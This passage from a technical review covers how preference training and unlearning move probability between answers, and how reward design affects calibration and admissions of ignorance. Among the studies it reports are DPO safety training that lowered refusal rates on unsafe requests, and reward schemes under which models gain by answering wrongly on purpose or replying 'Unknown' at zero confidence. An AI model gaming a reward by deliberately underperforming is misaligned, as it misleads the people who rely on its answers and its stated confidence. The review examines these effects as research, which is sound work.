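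They then tracked the log-probabilities of the three groups during training. Both methods initially raised the probability of the most likely group as that of the unwanted answer fell. This gain disappeared under gradient ascent as the model broke down, but it lasted under NPO. This is good evidence that the squeezing effect can move probability to restatements of the same content.

It also seems to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's finding that rephrasings of a rejected answer lose probability quickly. The difference may come from how probable the unwanted answer was before it was suppressed. The model in the TOFU experiments had memorized that answer almost perfectly, so suppressing it freed a lot of probability for other answers, and paraphrases were the most likely alternatives. In ordinary preference data, the rejected reply usually has little probability to begin with. A hallucination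 that the model repeats confidently is more like the TOFU case.

### Answers with the opposite meaning

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a worse outcome in DPO. The model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token, and they trained it on one prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

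| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the last row, the displacement is benign because the model still agrees. In the other rows, it is partly or wholly catastrophic because probability moves to tokens with the opposite meaning.

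With free logits, DPO could not lower the chosen token at all, as the earlier calculation for Canberra and Melbourne showed. The explanation must therefore lie in what the tokens share. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_v$. If a DPO step changes only $h$, it moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, from the rejected token's vector towards the chosen one's. The logit of any token $z$ then changes by

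$$\Delta z_z = \eta\,\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-}\rangle$$

In an invented example with two dimensions, agreement and emphasis, "Yes" is $(1, 0)$, "No" is $(-1, 0)$, and "Never", a stronger and more emphatic refusal, is $(-1.5, 1)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by $(0.5, -1)$, which is slightly towards agreement. The logit of "Never" falls by $1.75\eta$ and that of "No" by $0.5\eta$, while that of "Yes" rises by $0.5\eta$. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", training widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but the log-probability of "No" falls by $0.04\eta$ while that of "Yes" rises by $0.96\eta$.

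The same problem appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer each unsafe request twice, labeled refusals as preferred over compliance, and used DPO solely to train the models to refuse. Refusal rates instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models had generated the rejected answers themselves, so on-policy sampling did not prevent the displacement.

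For over 70% of the requests, however, both answers were refusals, so most of the rejected answers had correctly refused. The result therefore partly illustrates the danger of mislabelled negatives. Mislabelling isn't the whole explanation, because refusals also declined when Razin and colleagues trained on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

### When similar answers move together

Razin and colleagues derived a score to predict which pairs cause displacement. It compares the summed hidden states of the two answers, where $h_k^{+}$ and $h_k^{-}$ are the states from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected answer:

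$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{+},\; \sum_k h_k^{-} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^{+} \Big\rVert^2$$

Models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and with low scores it rose. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, barely predicted these changes.

This complicates the case for training against near misses, because lowering the probability of a near miss can also lower that of the correct answer if the model represents the two as similar. The effect depends on those representations, and the result for edit distance suggests that sharing most of the correct answer's words does not necessarily make a near miss a problem.

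Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, demonstrated this spillover on a small scale. After one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed, as their theory predicted. But an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data and the theory predicted no change. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this drop to the same spillover, since a step meant for one answer also changes others that resemble it.

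Spillover could help as well as harm. A training step against "Sydney" may also lower the probability of "It's Sydney", which would save the developer from listing every phrasing. Kim and colleagues tested only an answer similar to the chosen one, so their experiment does not show whether an error's paraphrases also become less likely.

### Correct answers that barely gain under GRPO

In GRPO, correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem often share most of their reasoning, so spillover should be common. To measure it, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight solutions to each problem and kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect ones. For each of these, they made one GRPO update, recorded the change in the log-likelihood of the correct solutions, and reset the model before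 the next problem.

Deng and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, penalizing incorrect solutions, and found that the correct solutions to many problems became only slightly more likely. With one of the models, DeepSeek-1.5B, a significant share became less likely. When the researchers trained only on correct solutions, without the penalties, the gains were several times larger for many of these problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the correct solutions to some problems gained more with the penalties than without them.

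Gains were smallest when the incorrect solutions were nearly right. In one solution, which had to count the odd primes below 30, the model listed all the primes correctly but then left 29 out of the odd ones and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized every step equally, including the correct ones. Other solutions counted as errors had the right answer in the wrong format.

Their remedy, NTHR, finds the tokens in wrong solutions whose penalties would most lower the likelihood of correct solutions, and removes or reduces those penalties. In the problem about primes, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Easing the penalty on the selected tokens raised the likelihood of correct solutions much more than easing it on the same number of random tokens.

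Accuracy improved less. Across five maths benchmarks, NTHR raised the average score by 0.8 to 2.4 points compared with GRPO. The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, came entirely from AMC, a competition test on which the model solved five more problems out of 40. The average on the other four tests was almost unchanged.

Deng and colleagues tracked the correct solutions that the model had sampled, so these results don't establish that the probability went to other errors. It may have gone to other correct solutions. Training only on correct solutions raised the probability of the sampled ones more than GRPO did, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 39.8% on the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% after GRPO. A small gain for a correct solution therefore doesn't always mean worse training.

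### Suppressing the alternatives as well

If probability moves to the model's next favourite answers, a developer can suppress those too. Li and colleagues propose two ways to do this. BS-T works on tokens. Ordinary suppression pushes down only the unwanted token $y$, whereas BS-T divides the push between $y$ and the model's $k$ most likely tokens. With $q$ for the model's distribution over those $k$ tokens, rescaled to sum to one, the step on the logits is

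$$\Delta z = -\eta\big[(1-\lambda)(e_y - p) + \lambda\,(q - p)\big]$$

This equation suggests that BS-T may do less than it is meant to. If the top $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, $q$ is almost equal to $p$ and the second term nearly vanishes, leaving ordinary suppression with a smaller step. In the Australian example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and only Sydney and Canberra in the top $k$, Canberra's share of the probability that Sydney loses falls from 74% to 65%. With all four answers in the top $k$, the shares don't change.

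BS-S works on whole answers. It samples up to five confident answers from the model to each question and trains against them along with the original target. The table shows TOFU scores, which combine forgetting and general usefulness, for Llama-3.1-8B when it had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The last two columns are for Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues trained to forget hazardous biology. The biology questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. MMLU tests general knowledge.

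| Method | TOFU, 1% | TOFU, 5% | TOFU, 10% | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 64% | 58% |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 27% | 44% |
| BS-T | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 26% | 52% |
| BS-S | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 26% | 54% |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | – | – |

BS-S beat NPO by 0.01 to 0.07 in all nine settings, which combined three model sizes with three amounts of forgetting. BS-T stayed within 0.02 of NPO in eight of the nine, which is consistent with the equation. During training, both BS methods lowered the probability of the most likely alternatives, while NPO raised it.

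The judge model's ratings are harder to use. Li and colleagues report that their methods score higher on both naturalness and similarity, and count this as better forgetting. But their instructions to the judge define a similarity of 5 as identical meaning, so a higher score should mean that the model still states the old facts. They may have reversed the scale afterwards. Until that is clear, the ratings are not evidence that paraphrases became rarer.

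Suppression can also go too far. On a test of forgetting books, BS-T and BS-S lowered the model's score for knowledge of the books to zero, while a model never trained on them scored 0.30. The score for knowledge the model was supposed to retain fell from 0.69 to about 0.39.

### Easing off unlikely errors

Another approach is to stop pushing once an error has become unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate

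$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 50. For a one-token answer, the gate would leave the push on Sydney at 0.60 almost unchanged, halve it for Melbourne at 0.10 and reduce it to under 1% for an error at 0.001.

The table gives changes in log-probability for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on preference pairs from chats. IPO and Cal-DPO are existing variants of DPO that discourage the gap between chosen and rejected answers from growing without limit.

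| Method | Chosen answers | Gap between chosen and rejected | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| Longer fine-tuning, then DPO | −12.20 | +8.86 | −20.27 |
| IPO | −0.95 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | +8.48 | −1.42 |

Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the model's most likely answers rose by 5.85, while that of all other answers fell. With the gate, the chosen answers became more likely and the unrelated ones barely changed. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 7.31 instead of 26.35, which still made them about 1,500 times less likely and should be enough for most purposes. Cal-DPO achieved nearly the same result without a gate, so limiting the gap between chosen and rejected answers may matter more than the exact method.

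The second row is evidence against Ren and Sutherland's remedy of making the rejected answers likely before DPO. In that row, the chosen answers lost as much probability with the remedy as without it.

The gate was also tested with three other models and a second dataset, and the chosen answers gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The evidence that the models' own answers improved is weaker. Judge models preferred the gated versions' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons covered only 30 prompts, and nobody checked whether the answers were true.

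Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, get a similar effect by changing the loss. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one. Suppose the chosen answer's probability hasn't changed, the rejected answer's has dropped to 0.5% of its original value, and $\beta$ is 0.01, as in their experiments. SquaredPO's loss for the pair is then almost zero, while DPO's has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.67, so DPO keeps pushing the two probabilities apart.

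They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. The chosen summaries still became less likely on average, but by much less than with DPO. After four epochs, a judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's only 34.7% of the time. The figure for SquaredPO was 51.0%, so it clearly beat DPO but hardly improved on the original model.

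In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) change the optimizer instead. Before each update, their method slightly shifts the output layer's weights and computes the gradient at the shifted weights, which reduces movement in the directions where the loss curves most. They prove that this slows the rise of the most confident wrong class when the steps are small and the shift has the right sign. A shift with the opposite sign makes squeezing worse. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of the chosen answers and stopped the most likely answers from gaining probability.

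### Raising a correct answer at the same time

All these methods limit the damage from suppression, but they don't direct the lost probability toward a correct answer, as training on that answer does. In the less knowledgeable model, a step against Sydney alone raises Canberra's probability by $0.011\eta$. A step that also raises Canberra's logit, as DPO does, increases its probability by $0.078\eta$, about seven times as much. Melbourne still receives 51% of the probability Sydney loses, because it started at 0.25 and Canberra at only 0.05.

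Razin and colleagues tested this idea in their refusal experiment by adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen answers, which prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores worked better and raised refusals above their original level. The two remedies can be combined, and both seem sensible for factual errors, but the first requires a correct answer for every question. The elimination argument was attractive because it seemed to remove that requirement.

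### How far this evidence applies to factual errors

In unlearning, any restatement of the target counts as a failure, but in error correction the next most likely answer may be the right one. Li and colleagues find that probability moves to the model's other likely answers. If the suppressed error is "Sydney" as Australia's capital, this shift is harmful when those answers are rewordings of "Sydney" but helpful when they are "Canberra". Their measurements support the claim that likely alternatives gain probability, but not that these alternatives are false.

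Their remedies transfer even less well. BS-T and BS-S suppress every confident answer, so in the Australian example they would make Canberra less likely as well as Sydney. To correct errors, a developer would need to check each alternative first and suppress only the false ones. RLVR already does this when it samples fresh answers in each round.

The experiments on hallucinations are some evidence against one-for-one replacement. Gu and colleagues' masked training cut the total number of false sentences by about two thirds, and the total would not have changed if every suppressed error had returned as another. The image studies also counted any object the model mentioned that was absent from the image, not just the ones in the training pairs. But we can't tell from these net totals whether the remaining errors survived training or replaced others, and the image studies would not count a wrong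 colour that replaced an invented object.

### A direct test

A direct test would measure the whole distribution of answers before and after training. Researchers could sample perhaps a thousand answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and label each group as correct, an admission of ignorance, the suppressed error, or another error. Without this grouping, a paraphrase of the suppressed error would look like a new answer.

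The most useful number would be the replacement share:

$$R = \frac{\text{probability gained by other errors}}{\text{probability lost by the suppressed error}}$$

With Sydney removed, $R$ is 0.25 for the familiar model and 0.875 for the less knowledgeable one. When $R$ exceeds 1, suppression increases the error mass, as in the earlier step against Melbourne, where $R$ is about 1.3.

The test would need a control model trained only on the correct answers, since that training alone would reduce some errors. It should also include questions that were not in the training data, where the model can't have memorized which answer to avoid. Rare errors would be the hardest to track. An answer with a probability of 0.01 appears only about ten times in a thousand samples, so researchers would have to pool such errors across many questions.

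For maths, much of the data needed to answer this may already exist. Zhu and colleagues calculated pass@k from sampled answers, and tabulating the wrong final answers in those samples would show whether new mistakes had replaced the model's most common ones.

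## Does penalizing confident errors improve calibration?

Penalizing confident errors improves calibration only if the model also gets a matching reward for confidence in correct answers. Otherwise the model scores best by reporting no confidence in any answer. Several groups have added a matched reward to reinforcement learning, and the confidence their models stated became much more accurate, often with little loss of correct answers. Hardly anyone has tested whether training against plausible errors also improves calibration.

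### Two sums

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind, cannot tell which, and must state a confidence $q$ with each answer. A wrong answer loses $q$ points, and a right answer gets no points for confidence. The average score is then $-0.3q$, which is highest at $q = 0$. A harsher penalty makes the score fall faster as $q$ rises, but the best confidence to state is still zero.

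The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, also charges the model for doubting a correct answer. It is the squared gap $(q - a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower is better. Its average here is

$$0.7\,(1-q)^2 + 0.3\,q^2 = (q - 0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is lowest when the model states exactly 70%. The table gives the average scores, with the sign of the Brier score reversed so that higher is always better.

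| Stated confidence | Wrong costs $q$ | Right earns $q$, wrong costs $q$ | Brier score, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The middle scheme, which resembles ConfClip's reward, gives the highest average reward for claiming certainty, even though it looks balanced. If the model were right less than half the time, claiming zero confidence would give the highest average reward.

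A scoring rule is proper if, for every true probability $p$ of being right, no stated confidence $q$ scores better on average than $q = p$. It is strictly proper if every other $q$ scores worse. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

Penalizing errors more heavily can remove the incentive to report calibrated confidence. If the Brier term for wrong answers counts $w$ times as much, a model that is right with probability $p$ scores best by stating a confidence of $p / (p + w(1-p))$. With $w = 2$, a model that is right 70% of the time scores best by stating about 54%.

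### An experiment with rising penalties

In *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*, Nair and Sinaga (2025) trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a standard toy problem. One output predicted the class and another gave a confidence score. They then increased the weight of a penalty on confident errors.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
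|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 94.1% | 0.13 | 0.82 |

The penalty made the network less confident without making it less accurate, so calibration got worse. The network was already badly underconfident before any penalty, so no method that lowers confidence could have improved its calibration. In the published algorithm, nothing trains the confidence output when the penalty weight is zero, so the 0.41 is probably close to what an untrained output would produce.

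It is also unclear which penalty they used. The printed formula is a Brier score with different weights for right and wrong answers, so it does reward confidence in correct answers. By the calculation above, errors would need about a hundred times the weight of correct answers to bring the best confidence down to 0.13. A revised version with adaptive penalties reached a calibration error of 0.07 and an average confidence of 0.88.

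Nair and Sinaga conclude that no network can learn varied, well-calibrated confidence from right-or-wrong feedback. They argue that each outcome carries at most one bit of information, and that a correct answer gets the same feedback whether the model should have been 60% or 90% sure.

Over many answers, training with the Brier score moves a model's confidence toward its accuracy. Each correct answer pushes the confidence $c$ up in proportion to $1-c$, and each wrong answer pushes it down in proportion to $c$. If the model gets a kind of question right 60% of the time, these pushes balance at $c = 0.6$. For questions it gets right 90% of the time, they balance at 0.9. This requires the model to distinguish the two kinds of question.

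The paper contains evidence against its own conclusion. One of its lemmas proves that the true probability minimizes the Brier score, and on synthetic medical data, ordinary right-or-wrong training passed the paper's tests for both calibration and variety of confidence. The variety test is also unfair to accurate models. It requires the standard deviation of a model's confidence to be above 0.15, but for a perfectly calibrated model that is right 99% of the time, it cannot be above 0.10.

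### Adding a proper score to the correctness reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied this to language models. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence. The reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A right answer given with confidence $q$ scores $1 - (1-q)^2$, and a wrong one scores $-q^2$. At 90% confidence, the scores are 0.99 and −0.81.

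The first term, for correctness, is necessary because the Brier score alone would reward deliberate errors. A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right gets an average of $-p(1-p)$ from the Brier term, or −0.21 at 70%. It could raise this to zero by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. With the correctness term, the average becomes $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is 0.49 at 70% and still zero for nonsense. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

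Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, once on HotpotQA and once on maths problems. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with a second model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. ECE is expected calibration error. The last two columns give averages over other kinds of tests, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

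| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLVR and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLVR and second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
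| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| | Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the training tasks by less than a point and greatly reduced the calibration error. On unfamiliar tests, the error was still 0.21 to 0.25, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is high. The variant first fine-tuned on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other tests was almost nine points lower than RLVR's.

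The RLVR rows suggest that the model claims near certainty about everything. Its calibration error would then equal its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA. This also explains why RLVR lowered calibration error on its training tasks, where the model became right more often. The RLVR model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.50, no better than chance. RLCR raised it to 0.69.

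Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without that analysis.

### Rewards that pay for giving up

The balance between the two terms matters because a model can exploit some rewards by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which ones. If the Brier term counts $k$ times as much as the correctness term, an honest model with probability $p$ of being right earns an average reward of $p - k\,p(1-p)$. With $k = 2$ this is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model gains by deliberately answering those questions wrongly. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the break-even point is about 65%.

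They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
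| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled Brier term halved accuracy on the hard questions but reduced it by only about a sixth on the easy ones, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

Tan and colleagues also show that a reward can punish confident errors much harder than RLCR does and remain proper. One of their schemes gives a reward of $q$, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and $q + \log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = p$. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a reward of −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. In most of their experiments, models trained with such rewards were less overconfident than models trained with milder ones, and models trained on correctness alone were the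 most overconfident. However, on one set of maths problems, training with the harsh scheme gave 33% accuracy on the easy problems, compared with 53% for the correctness reward.

### Proper rewards that still produce overconfidence

The training algorithm can make a model poorly calibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using the logarithmic score as the reward. With GRPO, the calibration error was 0.29. When they stopped dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, the error fell to 0.04, with almost no change in accuracy.

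Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores can make training favor overconfident predictions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model samples two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 scores better by 0.25. If it does not, 0.9 scores worse by 1.10. On average, 0.9 scores worse by 0.15, so training should discourage it. But after the division, the better-scoring prediction gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the size of the difference. The prediction 0.9 then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training makes it more common.

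In this experiment, all the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome. In RLCR, some answers in a group may be right and others wrong, so the bias may not be as large. It is still a good reason to leave out the division, as Tan and colleagues did.

A second problem is that reinforcement learning can only adjust confidence values that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses before training. The training update for each value is proportional to how often the model states it, which is also why the expected-reward loss has little effect on rare errors. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell but the AUROC did not rise, because the model had shifted its usual high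 numbers to match its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they fine-tune the model on its own answers, with corrected confidence values, before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. For wrong answers, they train the model only on the confidence value, so it does not learn to imitate the reasoning. This improved calibration and AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

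A third difficulty is that RLCR applies one reward to the whole response. If every answer in a group is wrong, standard GRPO gives the least confident one a positive advantage, as in the ConfClip example, so training makes that wrong solution more likely.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* avoids this with DCPO, a method that rewards the answer's tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. Averaged over five maths tests, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128 with DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 with RLCR. Having to state a confidence may explain part of RLCR's lower accuracy, since a model trained with plain GRPO scored 60.4% when it didn't state one and 57.4% when it did.

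### Stated confidence and answer probability

All these rewards act on the confidence the model states and do not directly make a false answer less likely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that most of a model's errors were low-confidence after calibration training, and concluded that training had changed how the model reports its uncertainty, not how it reasons. In the Australian example, such a model might still answer Sydney 60% of the time, but say that it is only 30% sure. This helps only users who read the stated confidence as well as the answer.

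A similar reward exists for the answer's own probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which each sampled answer earns 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the probability the model gave it. The average gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(a_y - \pi(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_y \big(\pi(y) - a_y\big)^2$$

so training reduces a Brier score over all the answers. Sydney would earn −0.60, Melbourne −0.10 and Canberra +0.75. A likely error costs more than an unlikely one, but a correct answer earns less the surer the model already is, the reverse of ConfClip. In *SanSi* (2026), a model that chooses among listed options had an average calibration error of 0.076 with this reward and 0.093 with supervised training, at about the same accuracy. This suits short lists of options better than free text, where one answer has many wordings.

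*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* measured both kinds of confidence before and after training. The figures are averages over the same five maths tests.

| Training | Confidence measured | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| GRPO | Answer probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |
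| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.753 |

GRPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of both answer probability and stated confidence, because accuracy rose by 11 points. But both became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence became nearly useless for this. The paper bases its claim that GRPO harms calibration on a different metric, which counts only overconfident bins and rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for answer probability. That metric exceeds the ECE here, which is impossible under the published formula, so the researchers must have calculated it differently.

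*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three training methods on the same seven tasks, starting from a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning. For multiple-choice tasks, it measured the model's confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, it asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

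| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but only DPO lowered AUROC. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the tenth of answers in which the DPO model was least confident had an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 58%. After supervised fine-tuning, the least confident tenth had the same accuracy but an average confidence of 0.61. This difference is expected in theory, because the fine-tuning loss is the logarithmic score and therefore proper, while DPO rewards only the gap between two answers.

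*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in preference-trained models. Fine-tuning on questions paired with correct answers lowered the models' calibration errors on multiple-choice questions from 14–20% to 2–7%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the original errors to the models putting nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it is right.

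### Little evidence on hard negatives

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of hard negatives. For rejected answers, Xie and colleagues used randomly chosen wrong options or, for open questions, an empty reply. GRPO penalizes the model's own likely errors, but it also rewards the model's correct answers.

The most relevant result is still from Zhang, Cai and colleagues' experiment with image captions. Plain DPO doubled the calibration error, but a version that gave less weight to captions the model already assigned low probability did not raise it. This suggests that easy negatives harm calibration more than hard ones, but it does not establish that hard negatives improve calibration. The method also included other changes, which may have contributed to the result.

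Two other studies use near misses, but neither settles the question. *RAG-Match* (2026) trains a model to rate search results, using the rating next to the correct one as the rejected answer. It calls this step calibration, but the aim is to stop the model from rating borderline results too highly, which is a matter of accuracy. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares on-topic passages that lack the answer with empty passages, but for a predictor of whether a question is answerable, not for a model that learns to avoid wrong answers.

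Preference training may make a model worse at spotting its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. But its accuracy also rose, so the remaining errors may simply have been harder to spot.

DPO can also target confidence itself. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds pairs of answers that make the same claims and differ only in stated confidence, so the rejected answer is the one with miscalibrated confidence. The paper argues that Brier rewards under GRPO work poorly for long answers because sampled answers differ more in their claims than in how well calibrated their confidence is.

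### Why higher entropy is not calibration

Models trained only on their wrong answers tend to keep a higher entropy than models trained with GRPO. This alone doesn't show that they are less overconfident, because entropy depends only on how widely a model spreads its probability, not on which answers are true. If Sydney and Canberra swapped probabilities in the Australian example, the entropy would stay the same while the chance of a correct answer rose from 0.25 to 0.60.

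Spreading probability over more answers improves calibration only if the model was overconfident. Suppose training lowers a model's confidence in its answers from 95% to 60% without changing its accuracy. The calibration error falls from 0.35 to zero if 60% of the answers are right, but rises from zero to 0.35 if 95% are right.

Researchers also usually measure entropy over next tokens, so higher entropy may reflect more varied wording rather than more uncertainty about the answer. For example, a model that always answers "Sydney" in the same phrasing has zero entropy. If it learns to choose evenly among ten phrasings, its entropy rises to 2.3 nats, even though it still always answers Sydney.

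Even a real fall in calibration error can come from the model becoming less confident on every question. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes methods that divide a model's logits by a large constant, mostly between 5 and 10. This lowers the model's average confidence, bringing it closer to its accuracy, which reduces the calibration error without teaching the model which of its answers are wrong.

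## Does the model become more honest about what it does not know?

Training against plausible errors does not by itself teach a model to admit ignorance. Lowering a wrong answer's probability can lead the model to give the right answer if it has learned it but a stronger association favors the wrong one. If the model doesn't have the answer, it will mostly just make a different guess. Several groups have therefore given "I don't know" its own reward. Their models answer wrongly far less often, but they also withhold some answers that would have been correct.

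### Errors despite knowing the answer

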